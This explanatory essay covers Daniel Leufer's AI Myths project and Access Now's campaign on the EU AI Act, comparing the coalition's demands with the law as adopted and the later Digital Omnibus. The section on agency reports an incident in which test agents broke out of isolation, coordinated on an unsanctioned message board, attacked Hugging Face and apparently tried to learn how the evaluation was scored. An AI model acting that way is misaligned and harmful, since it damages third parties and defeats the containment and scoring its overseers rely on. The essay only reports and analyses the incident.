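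Leufer's main evidence on social outcomes is the Fragile Families study. Its organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 data points on over 4,000 families and held a competition to predict six outcomes for children, parents and households. No entry was reasonably accurate, and the most advanced methods barely beat a century-old technique that used four data points.

His other example is COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found it no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, which had 137 features available.

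The COMPAS comparison shows that complexity added nothing, but prediction could still be useful if a simple rule does better than a tired judge. The Fragile Families result is more damaging because many teams tried different methods on the same rich data and all did badly. That suggests the data lacked the necessary information, in which case a more sophisticated model would not help. However, both studies tested the methods of their time, so they cannot show what current models would do with better records.

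AI has become very good at a different kind of prediction, forecasting world events. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. A forecaster of world events can search extensive public reporting and update the forecast as news comes in. Someone predicting how one child will do years from now has no such reporting, and the outcome may depend on a divorce or an illness that no database could have contained. The contest results therefore don't contradict Leufer's claim, and a company selling software to predict job performance shouldn't cite them as if they did.

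Some applications would remain mistaken no matter how much data they used. In 2020, researchers claimed they could predict "criminality" from pictures of faces. More than 1,000 experts signed a letter condemning the work, and the paper was withdrawn. The signatories argued that the category itself is racially biased, in which case a more powerful model would only reproduce the bias more faithfully.

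### Does AI have agency?

The site's page on agency begins with headlines, including one that announced that AI could now design cities and asked whether "we" should let it. According to AI Myths, researchers had used machine learning to analyse a survey about which streets people found beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly streets to match. The site's headline-rewriting tool has the serious purpose of putting people like these researchers back into the headline, so that readers can ask whose tastes they surveyed. If most of the respondents were young, White and middle class, the street-editing system might encourage gentrification.

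Mozilla says the myth overstates what AI can do, makes it less clear who is accountable when AI does harm, and hides human labour. The hidden workers include people who label training data for low pay and reviewers who listened to voice assistant recordings to find errors. The reviewers sometimes heard couples having sex or conversations with doctors.

An incident in July 2026 is a harder case than the headlines of 2020. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems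 to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Leufer's usual correction would change this headline to "OpenAI researchers used AI to break into Hugging Face". That is less accurate than the original because it implies that the researchers chose to attack. A better headline would be "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test", which names the company without implying that its staff intended the break-in or exaggerating what the agents could do.

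The point about accountability holds up much better. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has yet to decide, but the state can hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the agents acted in ways nobody had ordered, because people at OpenAI decided what to test and how to contain it.

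In the site's section on legal personality, the law student Rachel Jang had already argued that existing law could handle such cases without making an AI system a legal person, a status that might let its developer escape liability. Under strict product liability, a supplier is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the supplier was not negligent. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for the actions of another, so a court could treat an AI system as a kind of actor and still hold its owner liable.

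Many writers still insist that AI is only a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on its own conduct, and that machines currently cannot do these things. She is answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

Much of the disagreement comes from how "agent" is defined. The systems that attacked Hugging Face were agents if the word means something that pursues a result by steps nobody specified. A stronger definition requires intentions like a person's, and the systems' behaviour does not settle whether they had any, although coordinating an attack at least looks like forethought. Steinbrück accepts the weaker definition and rejects the stronger one, writing that an AI agent acts autonomously but "only appears to 'think'".

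In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the search for agency inside a model. They argue that agency is a status that people grant to one another and sometimes to machines, so researchers should study when people begin to treat a machine as answerable for its actions. They also warn that companies have an incentive to encourage this because it can shift blame from them to their software. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) raises a similar concern about policy documents. California's lawsuit shows that companies can still be blamed even when everyone calls their systems agents.

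### The word "AI" and the robot pictures

AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* argues that the vagueness of "AI" makes bad products sound impressive. Its example is Predictim, which offered to screen babysitters with "advanced artificial intelligence". In practice the software scanned the babysitters' social media posts and scored them for things like "attitude", with tools that could not recognise irony. The site has a tool that replaces "AI" in a sentence with a plainer term, such as "machine learning" or "a computer program". Another option is "complex information processing", the term preferred by two participants in the 1956 workshop that launched the field. The scholar David Leslie wondered whether Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have sold as well under the title *Super Complex Information Processing Systems*.

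The US government has since provided a clear example of what Leufer complained about. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition. Officials who follow the order will use the same name for a spam filter and a model that proves theorems, and will have no separate word for what Bostrom meant by the term.

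His suggestion to write "machine learning" instead helps less than it did, because that term also covers both the spam filter and the theorem prover. He gives better advice in Steinbrück's article, where he recommends whatever level of specificity is "necessary to make your point in a specific context".

AI Myths' complaint about pictures of AI still largely applies. *AI = shiny humanoid robots* mocks images of robots typing on keyboards, and also objects that the robots and the people beside them are nearly always white. It cites Beth Singler's study of 79 versions of a stock image in which a human hand reaches towards a robot's. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78. In January 2026, an article in The Conversation (2026) lamented that humanoid robots and artificial brains still dominated pictures of AI, with little basis in reality.

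## What did Leufer and Access Now seek in the EU AI Act, and what did they get?

The last of the site's eight myths, that governments can't regulate AI, leads most directly to Leufer's later work. Two Harvard law students wrote the page and Leufer edited it. In *We can't regulate AI*, Jang answers the claim that politicians know too little about AI to make laws for it. She argues that lawmakers can regulate what a technology does to people without being experts in how it works. In 1887 the US Congress required railway fares to be "reasonable and just", and it didn't need to understand steam engines to do so. Lawmakers considering live facial recognition can likewise ignore which algorithm is used and look at the result, which is mass surveillance. She thinks they should regulate it very strictly or ban it.

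Kathryn Mueller wrote the second half, on the claim that regulation kills innovation. She points out that carmakers resisted seatbelts but kept selling cars, and that a Dutch advertising agency made more money after EU data protection law led it to stop targeting individuals. She also asks which innovations deserve protection, since Clearview AI and Cambridge Analytica were both small, innovative companies.

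These examples show that an industry can survive regulation, but not what the rules cost or which products they prevented. Congress also lifted much of its control over railway prices in 1980, after several large railways had gone bankrupt, which complicates the railway example. The page makes a good case that governments can regulate AI, but the benefits of any particular law still have to justify its costs.

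### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, so a chatbot's users must know they are talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties. Lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules depart from Jang's advice to regulate effects and uses, because they apply to a model before anyone knows what people will do with it.

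### The campaign

Leufer was campaigning before a draft of the Act existed. In January 2021, Access Now and 61 other organisations called for red lines. The next month, Access Now promoted Reclaim Your Face, an official EU petition against biometric mass surveillance. In June, it joined more than 150 groups around the world in calling for a ban on public and private use of biometric surveillance.

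By then the Commission had published its proposal, with four bans. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which names Leufer as its contact, describes the proposal as "a workable framework" that needed serious changes. Much of the submission is alternative wording. For example, the draft's rules on emotion recognition covered only biometric data, which the draft defined as data that can uniquely identify someone. A company could have escaped the rules by arguing that heart rate or sweat cannot identify anyone. Access Now proposed covering any physical, physiological or behavioural data.

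Access Now also wanted the Act to state why a use deserves a ban and to let regulators add to the list of banned uses. *Here's how to fix the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, its September 2021 summary of these demands, notes that the consultation drew 304 responses, including one from the Council of European Dentists.

Access Now and EDRi also tried to get campaigners on disability, migration and policing to work together. That November, 115 organisations signed a joint statement, according to Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. Leufer said in Access Now's announcement that the EU had "a unique chance to set the global standard for AI regulation".

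The European Parliament moved closer to the coalition's position. Its April 2022 draft banned predictive policing aimed at individuals. Access Now welcomed the ban in a press release listed among Leufer's work, but objected that the draft did not ban other harmful practices. In June 2023 the full Parliament voted for a longer list of bans. Access Now called the vote historic, but complained that the bans did not protect migrants at the borders.

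The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments. Leufer's colleague Caterina Rodelli says in *The EU AI Act Part 1*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot recorded in February 2024, that the Council opposed the long list of bans. During the negotiations Access Now published three joint appeals, one of them against a clause that lets developers argue that their systems are not high-risk. The negotiators kept the clause in the deal they reached in December 2023. When the Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Access Now called it "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement".

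### Demands and outcome

In April 2024 the coalition compared the law with its demands in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Leufer was one of eleven named contributors. The table compares the main demands with the Act as adopted that year.

| Subject | What Access Now and its allies wanted | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | A ban in all publicly accessible spaces, for live and recorded footage, whoever uses it | Bans live use by police, with three exceptions; treats other uses as high-risk |
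| Predictive policing | A ban on predicting who will offend or reoffend | Bans such predictions if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | A complete ban, including in health care | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | A ban on inferring traits such as gender, race, politics, sexual orientation or migration status | Bans inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for law enforcement |
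| Migration | Bans on AI in border and migration control | Treats several uses as high-risk, with no ban specific to migration |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Impact assessments | An assessment by everyone who uses a high-risk system | Requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |

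The coalition's assessment is mostly accurate, but it wrongly describes the ban on biometric categorisation as limited to workplaces and education. That limit applies only to the ban on emotion recognition, and the categorisation ban also covers shops, landlords and most other users. The coalition also writes that the Act paves the way for legalising some live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. The Act does permit it, but police can use it only if their own country passes a law allowing it, and a country may set stricter rules or allow no use at all.

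Those three exceptions are narrower than in the Commission's draft. They cover searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects. The draft allowed live identification of suspects in 32 categories of crime, if the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Act lists 16 categories and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years.

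However, Access Now's main objection to the draft also applies to the final text. Access Now dismissed the distinction between live and recorded footage as almost meaningless, because people may stay away from a protest if the police can identify them afterwards. Clearview sold only identification from recorded footage. The Act does ban building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview did.

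The word "solely" narrows the ban on predictive policing considerably. Police may still use software to support an officer's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on facts linked to a crime. The ban also covers only predictions about people, so software that predicts which streets will have burglaries generally falls outside it.

The coalition gained least on migration. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so the ban on live identification does not apply there. The coalition points out that the high-risk list leaves out fingerprint scanners and software that forecasts migration. The EU's large migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

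Impact assessments were a gain, since the draft did not require users of AI systems to assess effects on fundamental rights. Amnesty International and its partners say they persuaded lawmakers to add the requirement. But most private employers that screen applicants with AI don't have to do an assessment. Organizations that must do one have to describe the risks and what they will do if harm occurs, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to decide whether the risks are acceptable. They don't have to consult the people affected, and police and migration authorities don't have to publish even a summary.

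Access Now also got some of the wording it sought. The final definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data identify anyone, and the ban on social scoring, which had covered only public authorities, now covers companies too. The Act falls short of what Access Now wanted, but on most subjects in the table it is closer to those demands than the Commission's draft was. The clearest exception is national security, because the draft exempted only military systems and the Act also exempts systems used for national security.

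### How much of this was Leufer's doing?

Leufer worked within large coalitions, so nobody can isolate his effect on the text. A close match between a demand and the final wording is weak evidence of his influence, because the EU's data protection authorities had also called for bans on facial recognition in public, emotion recognition and social scoring by companies, and Access Now repeatedly adopted their wording in its submission. Some Commission officials wanted bans too. Leufer recalls in the podcast that someone leaked a draft of the Commission's 2020 White Paper that discussed banning facial recognition, apparently knowing that the published version would leave that discussion out.

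The most specific evidence concerns emotion recognition. Leufer says policymakers kept telling the campaigners that autistic people needed the technology to recognise emotions. Through its existing contact with the European Disability Forum, the coalition consulted representatives of autistic people, who rejected the idea. According to Leufer, this strengthened the coalition's position and gave it an answer to take back to policymakers. This is his own account and doesn't show how many votes changed, but it explains how the coalition could do something Access Now could not have done alone.

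Fanny Hidvégi, then his manager, gave a similar account in her interview with the European AI Fund. She called the coalition the biggest win overall and said that her Brussels team was tiny compared with the number of people working on AI for companies, governments and EU institutions.

### Why governments wanted exceptions for the police

The governments' case rests on emergencies, and the exceptions that allow live identification in cases of child abduction and terrorist attack are the easiest to defend. The Act's recitals justify live identification where strictly necessary for a public interest that outweighs the risks. When the Council announced the deal in December 2023, it said the police must still be able to use AI in their vital work and keep sensitive operational data confidential. Governments could also point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

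Access Now agreed with the data protection authorities that there will almost always be enough suspects to justify keeping the cameras running. This is a strong objection to the exception for suspects, but a weaker one to allowing a short search for a particular child. The Act's non-public register lets a police force hide from the public that it uses a certain type of software at all. Confidentiality is a poor reason for that, though it is a good reason to hide the details of an investigation. The treaties don't settle the question of national security exceptions, since the coalition argues that the EU's highest court requires governments to justify them case by case.

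### Rights or risks?

Leufer's deeper objection is to the Act's design. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, Leufer and Hidvégi (2024) argue that the Act protects human rights less well because it departs from the rights-based approach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They also warn that other countries may copy the Act.

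Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé had made the case at greater length in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021), before the Act existed. They start from the fact that the GDPR gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see it, whatever the level of risk. Under a risk-based law, protection depends on a system's category. Software that guesses people's gender may look trivial and end up in a low category, although it systematically misgenders trans people. Companies that assess their own systems have a reason to play down the risks. The three also consider some uses, such as identifying everyone in a public square, incompatible with human rights, and think no safeguard can lower the risk enough.

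They proposed instead that anyone developing or using an AI system should have to show, through an impact assessment, that it does not violate human rights. This would apply to every system in every sector, and the case for proportionate duties is strongest against this broad scope. The maker of a spam filter would have to produce a useless assessment, and regulators would have less time to examine software that rejects job applicants. The principle of proportionality in the EU treaties also requires laws to go no further than necessary to achieve their aims.

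Six months later, Access Now itself moved towards proportionate duties, asking in its consultation response for impact assessments only from users of high-risk systems. Several of its proposed criteria for a ban also concern risk, such as a danger so severe "that even a low probability is intolerable". For emotion recognition, it accepted that lawmakers could add exceptions if scientists proved that the technology worked and did not undermine rights. That position is more flexible than a red line that holds however accurate a system becomes.

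The contrast with the GDPR is also less sharp than Leufer and Hidvégi suggest. The GDPR requires an impact assessment only where the risk is likely to be high. It also still applies to AI systems that process personal data, so the Act adds to the GDPR's rights without replacing them. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) goes further and argues that both laws, in practice, use rights as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Pavlidis, by contrast, defends the Act in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, arguing that fundamental rights serve as legal thresholds within its risk framework.

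Leufer and Hidvégi's criticism of who does the assessing is better supported. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, reaches a similar conclusion, that many of the Act's key provisions leave crucial tasks to developers without adequate oversight or redress. For example, the clause that Access Now opposed in 2023 lets a developer decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only does a narrow procedural task. Developers can't use this option for systems that profile people.

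Lawmakers could keep the risk categories and still fix much of this by checking those decisions and giving everyone affected a way to challenge them. The Act lets people complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but it doesn't let public interest groups file complaints on their behalf.

### The complaint that the Act goes too far

Other critics think the Act regulates too much. In a 2022 talk on the draft, summarized by the University of Oslo (2022), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo warned that some requirements were hard to meet, that the Act overlapped with existing laws, and that European innovation might suffer "a major setback". She also found its risk categories imprecise and its protection of affected people inadequate, which is close to what Leufer says.

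Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks the Act is badly designed, but his objection is that it doesn't follow the risk-based approach closely enough. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, supported his research.

In the podcast, Leufer replies to the innovation complaint by saying that "innovation" sometimes means anything new and sometimes means something new and good. He accuses lobbyists of switching between the two senses, and says he does want to stifle some innovation in the first sense, such as stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring another person's phone. This is a good defence of bans but a less useful reply to Raposo, whose complaint is also about the burden on products that nobody wants to ban. For example, a small company with a fair and accurate hiring tool still has to pay for its paperwork.

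### The Digital Omnibus and after

The concern about costs gained influence after 2024. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* cites that year's Draghi report on European competitiveness, which warned that too much regulation could deter investment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the final law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later.

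Its largest change was to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the rules for listed uses, including employment, education and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved by a year to August 2028. Because of the delay, as of December 2026 a police force using a high-risk system has no duty under the Act to carry out the impact assessment that Access Now and the coalition won.

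The Omnibus did not roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, and it raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Access Now argued in 2021 that labelling a pornographic deepfake does not undo the harm to the woman in it. It did not ask for this ban at the time, but the new rule follows the same reasoning.

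Enforcement became stronger in other ways. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the original Act has also allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

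Leufer's staff page lists later work by him and Access Now. In February 2026 they joined a call to reject an Omnibus proposal that would have deleted developers' duty to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Without a public register, outsiders would struggle to discover that a developer had used the exemption, let alone dispute it. *Artificial Insecurity*, a three-part series from the same month, examined how large language models can expose confidential data, damage the integrity of information and make digital systems less reliably available.

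In June 2026 Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They argued that AI speeds up attacks and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. The AI Act does not restrict this use, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.
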